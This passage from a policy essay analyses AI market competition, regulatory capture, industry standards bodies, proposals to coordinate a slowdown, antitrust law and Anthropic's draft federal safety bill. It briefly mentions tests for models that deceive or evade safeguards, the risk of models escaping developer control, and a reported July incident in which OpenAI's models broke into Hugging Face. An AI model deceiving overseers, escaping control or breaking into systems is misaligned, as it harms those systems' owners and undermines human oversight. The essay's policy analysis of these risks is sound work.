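One proposal is to make computing providers compete harder. Corrigan doubts that the government should create new private cloud companies, because data centres are so expensive to build that the market might consolidate again. He prefers rules that make it easier to leave a provider, such as common technical standards and a ban on the fees that cloud companies charge customers for moving their data out. Suppose a startup would save $200,000 a year by moving to a cheaper cloud but must pay $300,000 to transfer its data. It would take 18 months to recover the fee, and many startups cannot plan that far ahead. Without the fee, its current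 provider would have to match the lower price or lose the customer.

Corrigan also discusses a public cloud that the government would own and run, as it does the Postal Service. Private providers would have to compete with a seller that did not seek a profit. Unlike NAIRR, the service would not depend on private clouds to administer it. It would still have to buy chips, mostly from Nvidia, and when computing time was scarce, officials would decide which developers got it. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a developer might hesitate to rely on a service that a hostile administration could withdraw.

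The second goal is to let developers compete on equal terms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft use their own computers at cost, while competitors pay them a markup, so Corrigan suggests that antitrust authorities could separate the cloud businesses from the rest of each company. This would change the market the most but take the longest, and he accepts that court cases can last so long that the damage becomes irreparable. In the meantime, the government could fund research into models that need less computing power and support open models through grants and its own purchases.

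Finally, Corrigan wants to keep distribution open. A good model will not win many customers if office software, phones and app stores all steer users to their owners' models or a partner's. The two leading office suites are Microsoft's, which uses OpenAI's GPT by default, and Google's, which uses Google's own Gemini. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from some kinds of favouritism, and a similar American rule would help a newcomer that could not afford to build its own office suite. Corrigan notes that it is unclear which American agency would enforce such a rule.

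Corrigan cites research finding that competition increases innovation up to a point, then reduces it because companies earn too little to pay for research and rivals copy them too quickly. Open-weight developers may already be close to that point, which is an argument for grants as well as market rules.

### Could newcomers capture the subsidies?

By Stigler's reasoning, a subsidy open to every developer is hard for a few companies to capture, because new firms enter the market and take a share. The risk of capture grows when officials must choose the recipients. They have to decide what counts as a newcomer, how open a model must be and whether a company with foreign investors is American, and each definition can exclude a competitor.

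Established companies could collect much of the money even if officials chose recipients well. If a startup receives a $100 million grant and spends $80 million of it on computing, most of the grant ends up with a cloud company and its chip supplier. Nvidia is especially well placed to benefit, since it sells the chips, invests in Reflection and publishes its own models. In his August essay, Zuckerberg also urged Washington to support American open-source efforts. Meta can easily pay for its own training, so a grant to Meta would probably fund only work it would have done anyway.

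New companies also lobby for favourable rules. At a meeting with officials in June 2026, a representative of Reflection argued that open-source models should get capability-based exemptions from the planned review framework, according to a report that Lambert quotes. Reflection had not yet published a model, but it already had its agreement with the Pentagon. The framework, which officials completed in August, exempts open-weight models. The exemption also helps Reflection's competitors, including the Chinese ones, so the lobbying was not ladder-pulling.

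Restrictions on Chinese models would test American open-weight developers more severely. The draft defence bill would exclude those models from the Pentagon, removing the strongest open competitors to Beam and Ergo. If Washington also paid American companies to build replacements, those companies would have a direct interest in keeping the restrictions, whatever the evidence about security.

The form of the support can limit these problems. A government could give researchers and startups computing credits that they can spend with any provider. It could also require recipients to publish their weights and methods under a permissive licence, so that competitors benefit too. An encouraging precedent is a 1956 antitrust settlement that made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents without royalties. Corrigan cites economists who found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications then rose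 by 15%, much of it from small and medium-sized companies.

Ai2 comes closest to this approach today, because anyone can use what it produces, including its data and code. Nvidia's grant to Ai2 still gives Nvidia a say in which open research gets done, and the results help sell its chips. But a company that builds a competing model from Ai2's work owes nothing to Ai2 or Nvidia.

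## Industry standards bodies and the request for antitrust relief

A shared safety test could let a country have more AI developers without competition pushing them to skip precautions, but someone has to write the test and pay for it. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body that the industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee.

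His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms. It writes and enforces rules, licenses people who sell securities and watches the markets for manipulation, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It runs on its members' fees and answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

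### From voluntary review to market access

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggested that a model should count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on benchmarks that the standards body would choose and update. Developers would share these models for review up to 30 days before release, the same period as in Trump's June executive order. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and a model's attempts to deceive people or get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with the national security tests.

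Review would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the dangers became serious enough. Hassabis said that his talks with the administration sounded "very positive" and that the body could ideally be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

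The labs would help write the first tests. Later the standards body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Models below the frontier, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt, but the rules could cover any frontier model, open or closed, American or foreign.

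A threshold based on benchmarks avoids two problems with the state laws. It can rise with the frontier, so it need not eventually cover ordinary models, and it would cover a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous one. But a startup that reached the frontier would face tests its competitors had helped write. A test designed on the assumption that developers can monitor their users would shut out open-weight models. The open-source representatives on the board could object, though Hassabis did not say how many seats they would have.

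FINRA's funding model would also work differently with only a few members. FINRA has some 3,000 member firms, so few of them matter much to its budget. If five AI labs split a $500 million budget equally, each would pay $100 million, and a lab that left during the voluntary stage would cut the budget by a fifth. Compulsory fees would remove that threat, but the body would still get most of its technical knowledge from the same five companies.

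The second stage would require frontier models to pass the review before they could be sold in the United States. Moonshot, for example, would have to submit its next Kimi model or lose its American hosts. That would restrict Chinese open-weight models more than anything officials did in July, although American models would have to pass the same tests. Hassabis published his plan two days before Kimi K3 came out, so he was not reacting to its success.

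Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the proposal, and Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security staff and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. The exemption addresses most of this concern for now, because few startups are near the frontier.

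Altman had proposed a more ambitious plan in the Financial Times. As Axios summarises it, he wanted a US-led international forum, loosely modelled on the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, that would certify countries and companies as well as safety standards. Anyone who did not comply could lose access to frontier models and to markets. Hassabis's body would control only what developers could sell in the United States, whereas Altman's forum could also decide who could buy. A startup in an uncertified country might lose the OpenAI model its product was built on, even if it had done nothing wrong itself. The threat of losing access would give governments a strong reason to adopt common safety rules, but only because OpenAI and a few other companies own models that everyone else wants. A good open-weight model would weaken that threat, so the forum's members would have a reason to restrict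 open weights.

### What Amodei asked for

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the industry to slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) lists the essay's three steps.

1. Every frontier lab would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models.

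2. AI labs in democratic countries would commit to a common set of rules, with the industry doing at least some of the regulating.

3. The United States and China would coordinate on AI development.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, its evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Altman promised within a day that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

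Amodei also asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could hold certain conversations about safety without breaking the law. He thought government mediation would help, but that governments needed only to permit the talks. Accounts differ on how far the waiver would reach. Constantin describes permission to talk, while the headline of Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) describes permission to coordinate on pace. The difference matters a great deal because competitors can discuss how to test for a dangerous ability without agreeing to sell less.

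### Why a slowdown looks like a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit what they sell, or to fix its price, so that customers cannot get a better deal from any of them. An agreement to slow AI development can have the same effect. Imagine two labs that must each decide whether to race or slow down. Racing costs a lab $20 billion a year and slowing down costs $10 billion. If both race, customers pay each lab $30 billion. If both slow down, customers still pay each of them $28 billion, because nobody else offers anything better. But if only one slows down, it keeps just $10 billion in sales and its rival takes $45 billion. The yearly profits are then:

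| | Lab B races | Lab B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A races | A $10 billion, B $10 billion | A $25 billion, B nothing |
| Lab A slows down | A nothing, B $25 billion | A $18 billion, B $18 billion |

Lab A and Lab B each earn more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn $10 billion each. Each would earn $18 billion if they could trust one another to slow down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the term for the labs' position in July, because no company could risk slowing down alone.

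One argument for letting the labs act together is that a lab that paused alone would do little for safety, because less careful competitors would take its place. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks, asked every lab to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused.

But the profits in the table don't account for safety. Two companies that cared only about money would want the same agreement as two that feared a disaster, so nobody can tell from the labs' enthusiasm for a slowdown which kind they are.

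Such a pact would also give its members a new reason to shut out other developers. If Moonshot or Amazon kept improving its open-weight models while the members slowed down, the members would start to lose customers. A sincere safety pact would have the same problem, because outsiders could still release dangerous models. In June the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, warned that a slowdown that let "the least cautious actors" catch up could leave everyone less safe. The members would therefore press the government to restrict everyone else, and they would have a respectable argument for doing so.

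### What the law already allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms. But agreements to fix prices or limit output are so likely to hurt customers that courts condemn them without this weighing. If a court saw a coordinated pause as a limit on output, the labs could not defend it by showing that it had made the world safer.

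The labs might lose even if the court did weigh the benefits. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition gives better results. Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic about AI, where the people at risk are mostly not the labs' customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

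The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes four ways for developers to stop work when a model shows dangerous abilities. Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each roughly as follows.

| How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
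| The labs agree to pause under set conditions | High |
| Each lab has its own contract with a shared auditor, who triggers the pause | Lower, but one lab's failed test still holds back the others |
| A law requires labs to test and pause | Little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Features such as firm commitments, inspection and penalties for cheating would make an agreed pause effective, but they would also prove that an agreement existed.

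Existing antitrust law lets the labs do a good deal without a waiver. Any of them can slow down on its own or let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do without one. A company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though a favourable answer does not bind private plaintiffs. Competitors can also generally lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition, so antitrust law does little to prevent regulatory capture. A waiver would matter most for a binding agreement between labs that no statute required.

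A slowdown coordinated by Hassabis's standards body would probably be easier to defend than a private pact, but only if Congress gave the body that power and federal officials supervised its use. Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. In the meantime, he suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue new guidelines explaining when they would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright. He opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI labs.

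An American waiver would not apply in Europe. Constantin reports that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004, and has since offered comparable protection for standards agreed between competitors only if they concern sustainability.

### A lawsuit, and the charge of a ruse

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in federal court in California, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs rely entirely on press reports and public statements by the companies' executives, and describe a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

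Musk's three words of approval are weak evidence of an agreement, and a promise to admit evaluators does not limit anyone's output. Later events give the plaintiffs a better argument. Stan reports that, two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption. A day later, the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The case looks weak if that work covered only testing methods, but much stronger if the companies discussed when to train or release models.

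In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a Washington Monthly essay, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further than the plaintiffs and call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The table of profits gives some reason for suspicion, since a slowdown could raise the labs' profits without improving safety. But the request was made in a public essay and invited the lawsuit that followed, which would be odd for a ruse. Congress could grant relief for safety talks without permitting a pact on output. It could require the labs to publish the subjects they discuss, ban any exchange of prices or release dates, let smaller developers attend, and end the waiver after a year.

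The labs have also helped create the demand for a slowdown. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, the July petition by lab employees. The petition is therefore not fully independent of the companies it would restrain, though the employees may well believe all of it.

Karpf, writing for Tech Policy Press, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to his remedy. He argues that Amodei is asking the government to require every lab to use the tests and audits that Anthropic already uses, and that all of Amodei's proposals benefit the company, which Karpf regards as the current leader of the race. A slowdown tends to keep competitors in their current order, which would benefit a leader. But Anthropic's rivals would save money too, and Anthropic would give up the chance to extend its lead.

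Karpf is more persuasive about the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors are there because the law requires it. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who works among Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with its client Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

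The right to publish is a partial answer, because an evaluator who can speak freely can embarrass a company without having the power to fine it. The right would be worth more if the company could not end the arrangement after the evaluator publishes. Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself, because by July Amodei had called for a federal agency that could block the release of a dangerous model.

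### The White House Accord

Trump responded to the calls for regulation with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) He called the one-page document "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

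The companies promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and have a board committee review the findings. The accord adds that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Amodei called the accord only "a start".

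The accord contained no dates, but the White House published deadlines on 3 December after a meeting with the six companies, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors are therefore due to be hired a month before the standards are due, and the companies have no deadline for finishing the audits.

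Each company chooses its own auditor and writes the standards the auditor applies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a lab's controls and then certify them. It could also accept an assignment that left out the worst dangers, and customers might take its favourable report as approval of the whole system.

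Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties and independent checks on their work. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from a rule that kept out unaccredited competitors. The rule might still be a good one. But if officials copied their definition of an auditor from accounting, they could exclude small research groups that know much more about AI models than the large audit firms do. Those firms would then have captured a rule meant to restrain the labs.

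The accord places no duties on startups or open-weight publishers that haven't signed it, so it does not shut out new competitors. The greater danger is that it protects the labs from stricter rules. Basu describes it as making self-regulation Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures, and a company that has hired an auditor can tell Congress that a law is unnecessary. Illinois will at least require audits, though not until 2028.

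### Private regulators that compete

One proposed remedy would keep the expertise of private auditors but give the government more control over them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. The government would set targets for results, such as a limit on how often a model may help with a cyberattack, and license private regulators that showed they could meet them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator and follow its rules, and the regulators would compete to offer the cheapest or least disruptive way of meeting the targets. Officials would check the results and revoke the licence of any regulator that fell short.

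Dean Ball's 2025 framework for private governance is a milder proposal in which developers could choose whether to join. Those that joined would get protection from some lawsuits over what other people did with their models.

Regulatory markets could resist capture because officials would not need to understand every detail of how a lab trains its models, so they would depend less on the labs' own explanations. A lab that won over one regulator would not have won over the others, and a regulator that was lenient with its clients would risk its whole business. Regulatory markets could also help newcomers. An open-weight developer could hire a regulator that had worked out how to test models before publication, instead of following a rule written for closed services, as long as the regulator's method met the government's target.

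A system of licensed regulators competing for clients works much better with hundreds of clients than with five. A regulator that earns $40 million a year from 500 clients, each paying $80,000, can afford to lose one by being strict. If the same income came from two clients paying $20 million each, a lab that threatened to leave would put half of it at risk, and regulators would have a strong reason to compete by being lenient. The government would also hesitate to take away a regulator's licence if that would suddenly leave two of the country's five leading labs without a regulator.

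The threat of losing a licence works only if officials notice failures, and the most serious failures are rare. Suppose a careful regulator keeps its clients' combined risk of a catastrophe to 1% a year, while a careless one allows 3%. Over five years, the careful regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the careless one has an 86% chance, so officials could not tell them apart by waiting. They could instead measure smaller things, such as how models behave in tests, but that would require some of the technical knowledge that the system was supposed to spare them from needing. If they got it from the labs or the private regulators, the officials themselves would be at risk of capture.

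The government could reduce the pressure by assigning each lab a regulator at random, changing the assignments every few years, and paying the regulators from a fund that all the labs contribute to. A lab could no longer threaten to take its money elsewhere. But the regulators would no longer compete for clients, and the system would be much like an ordinary government agency that hires contractors.

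## Anthropic's proposals for federal law

In June 2026, Anthropic published a plan for a federal law that suggested shared funding and random assignment for outside evaluators. Four months later, someone leaked a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let a lab pay its own evaluator and let the evaluator certify itself.

### Testing modelled on aviation

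In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that the government should regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, models would go through technical testing and auditing, and the government would block or reverse any release that fell short of high safety standards.

The FAA is a better precedent for newcomers than the Civil Aeronautics Board, but an agency that only certifies safety can still come to depend on the companies it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

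Amodei also explained why Anthropic hadn't asked for binding rules earlier. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite how the dangers would appear or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws. Amodei wrote that Mythos's hacking skills had since proved that AI models matter to national security, and that disclosure was no longer enough. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic began asking for compulsory tests once it had one of the strongest models.

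The accompanying framework (Anthropic, 2026) focuses on four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Developers would test for each, publish a risk report at least every six months, and tell a government agency about serious incidents within 15 days. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, so a large lab could pay far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

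Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to hire an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the developer's strongest models and an unredacted risk report, then publish a review of the developer's conclusions. Anthropic warned that labs might go "evaluator shopping" for whoever asked the least of them. It suggested that the government could license and rate evaluators, assign the best ones at random, pay them from a common fund and make them wait before taking a job at a lab. The waiting period would address Karpf's prediction that evaluators will end up applying to work for Anthropic.

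One of the security provisions would help the companies it covers by giving them official channels for warning the agency and one another about distillation. A smaller developer whose model was copied would not have access to those channels.

The framework would exempt most smaller developers. It would apply only to companies that develop models trained with more than 10^25 operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million, so the newer threshold would exempt more companies. The compute threshold is a tenth of the level in the state laws, so it would cover more models.

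### The draft that leaked in October

Politico published the draft bill on 16 October. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said it translated the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices that had asked what that might look like.

Anthropic's proposed bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and that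 it would have to prepare its own case and persuade a federal judge.

Evaluators would register with the department. A lab could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

The draft was weaker than the framework in several places.

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^25 operations |
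| Who can be an evaluator | Possible licensing and government ratings | Anyone who registers and self-certifies |
| Who pays the evaluator | Possible common fund or government money | The lab may pay |
| How to block a model | By an agency or through a court, as Congress chooses | Through a court, on the Commerce Department's petition |
| State laws on frontier safety | Stay in force unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Give way on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
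| Updating the rules | The agency reviews coverage yearly and can issue rules | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |

The last two differences make each other worse. Under the June framework, Congress would displace state safety laws only if it passed a strong federal law, which an agency could then keep up to date. Under the draft, states would lose much of their power to strengthen the rules and the Commerce Department would not gain it, so any improvement would need another act of Congress.

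### The bill already in Congress

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The bill came out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released in June that also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the discussion draft within hours. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support the bill.

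The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both require outside evaluators, and both would displace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois while leaving child-safety laws alone. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, identifies large differences. Anthropic's draft has no standards or licensing for evaluators, unlike the FRONTIER Act. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act would not do. Hashim thought the draft was better on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research, but much weaker overall.

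Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Having only a few large labs as customers would add to the pressure on auditors to do so, as it would in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets.

If the critics are right, the draft is an example of capture that weakens rules. Anthropic has influence in Congress because legislators regard it as the lab that wants strict laws. When it circulates a mild bill, a legislator who prefers mild rules can point out that even Anthropic asks for no more.

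Anthropic's influence may already have delayed one bill. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*, the news site Punchbowl reported in July that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a law on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a company can object to a bill for being too weak as well as too strong.

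### How hard it should be to stop a model

Safety advocates objected most strongly to the court procedure. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm to the public from leaving the model in use. He thought the bill would probably make court orders against dangerous models harder to get than they are now.

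In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its best models with a letter that gave no details of the danger. Under the draft's procedure, officials would have had to show a judge that Fable 5 posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is accurate, they would have lost. The procedure would also protect new developers, particularly those without allies in the administration.

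But the draft might not have prevented the June order. Cimino said the blocking procedure would not replace the government's export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Fable 5. The draft could therefore make it hard to stop a model through an open process based on safety evidence, while still letting the government use the more secretive export controls.

Cimino defended the court's role by comparing it with how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) took up that comparison in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He noted that workplace law lets the Labor Secretary get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He argued that the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI disasters cannot be undone.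 He also worried that officials would learn what was happening inside a lab mainly from an evaluator the lab had chosen.

A hypothetical example shows why a temporary order needs less proof than a permanent one. Suppose two weeks off the market costs a lab $500 million. Suppose also that leaving a truly dangerous model in use for those two weeks carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, blocking it for two weeks is worthwhile when

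p × $10 billion > (1 − p) × $0.5 billion

which is true whenever p is above about 5%. A permanent block would cost the lab much more, so officials should need much stronger evidence for it.

The June framework had already described such a compromise, in which an agency could impose a provisional remedy in an emergency, but the remedy would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. That would have limited the damage from a mistaken or malicious order without requiring officials to win a full case before acting.

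The harm levels came from California law, as Cimino said, but California uses them to define the risks that companies must plan for and report on. They are a far stricter test when used as a condition for stopping a model. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody died, and the damage was probably well short of $1 billion. A model that had just done something similar might stay on sale unless officials could show that much worse harm was imminent.

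Anthropic responded to the criticism within days. Cimino said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to bring it closer to the June framework. The revision would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the harm levels and that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He offered to discuss both points further but proposed no new text. Mowshowitz thought the promised changes dealt with details and that Anthropic had still not understood why a weak draft was harmful.

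Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government that has targeted it. That explanation fits the evidence better than a plan to hold back competitors, because the court procedure would protect every covered developer equally, including Anthropic's rivals.

### Sacks's objection and the November essay

David Sacks made almost the opposite complaint. On 17 October he wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected to the threshold of 10^25 operations.

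Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right, because he objected to which companies the bill covered and they objected to what it required. A law would deserve both criticisms, and would also benefit incumbents, if it made hundreds of small companies write reports but left officials almost powerless to stop a dangerous model from a large company.

Whether Anthropic's draft would do this depends on the exemption for smaller firms. It is unclear from coverage of the draft whether it kept the revenue and spending tests from June. If it did, a startup that trained a model above the compute threshold would have no obligations until its revenue or spending was very large. If it did not, the draft contradicted Amodei's claim, reported by Kahn in August, that Anthropic tries hard to favour smaller competitors in its proposals.

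In November Amodei proposed stricter rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators would work inside the labs, with access much like an employee's.
4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without people in control.
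5. The government would help to set the pace of development at the frontier.

Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and he wanted the government to be able to block risky training. He rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He also said Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators and would follow the other principles voluntarily as far as it could.

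The first three principles resemble what Anthropic already does, so they would place little burden on it. The speed limits would be a greater burden. A lab could still sell its new model during the wait, but could not use it to speed up its own research. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model in early December was 93 days behind the leaders, so a 90-day delay to the next model could erase most of that lead unless the followers had to wait too.

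Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's strategy gives it a reason to want that place. He hopes other labs will copy its safety practices, and wrote that this works better when Anthropic is ahead. A sincere belief like this can lead to the same policies as a desire for profit. It could also be harder to correct, because a company that thinks its lead makes the world safer may feel justified in defending that lead.

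Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. On 30 November he argued that a threshold of 10^25 operations was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 used for leading models. He said it would raise costs for smaller developers and give better-funded labs an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

### What it costs to reach a compute threshold

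The cost of a training run depends on how many useful operations a chip performs each second and how much the chip costs to rent:

cost = operations ÷ (operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

If a modern AI chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. A company that rented 10,000 chips could finish in a month. At the same rates, reaching the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, and Sacks's figure of 10^27 would cost $1.4 billion.

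These figures cover only the final training run and exclude staff, data and failed experiments. Even so, a startup that has raised $100 million could pay for a $14 million run, so Sacks is right that companies far smaller than OpenAI can afford 10^25 operations. If the law applied to such a startup, the earlier hypothetical compliance bill of $5 million a year would be more than a third of the cost of its training run.

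His comparison with the leaders is less reliable. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude had typically been too high. Those models therefore used less than ten times Anthropic's proposed threshold, rather than a hundred times.

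Kaplan's figures suggest that the gap in the state laws matters in practice, because a lab might reach the frontier while keeping all its models under 10^26 operations. Anthropic has an interest in publishing evidence for a lower threshold, but that threshold would also cover more of its own models.

### How a fixed line goes out of date

Better training methods make this problem worse over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that rate continues, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ 6^t operations after t years.

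| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost at today's chip prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7×10^25 | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8×10^24 | $4 million |
| 3 | 4.6×10^23 | $640,000 |

An ability that today takes just enough compute to reach the states' threshold would take less than Anthropic's lower threshold in about 15 months. More generally, LawAI warned in comments to a California working group that efficiency gains could make compute thresholds obsolete.

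Over time, a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations also covers more companies that pose little danger. In late 2028, for example, one startup might use 2×10^25 operations to train a model that handles insurance claims, because chips have become cheap enough that it needn't worry much about efficiency. Another might use 2.8×10^24 operations to build a hacking model as capable as one that needs 10^26 today. The threshold would cover the insurance model and miss the hacking model.

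Moving the threshold in either direction helps with only one of these errors. Lowering it to 2.8×10^24 would cover the hacking model, but also every developer able to spend $4 million on training. Raising it to keep pace with the leading developers would exempt the insurance startup but miss even more cheap and dangerous models. The yearly review in Anthropic's June framework would let officials correct an outdated number, but no single number would be right for both startups.

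### Revenue, spending and capability

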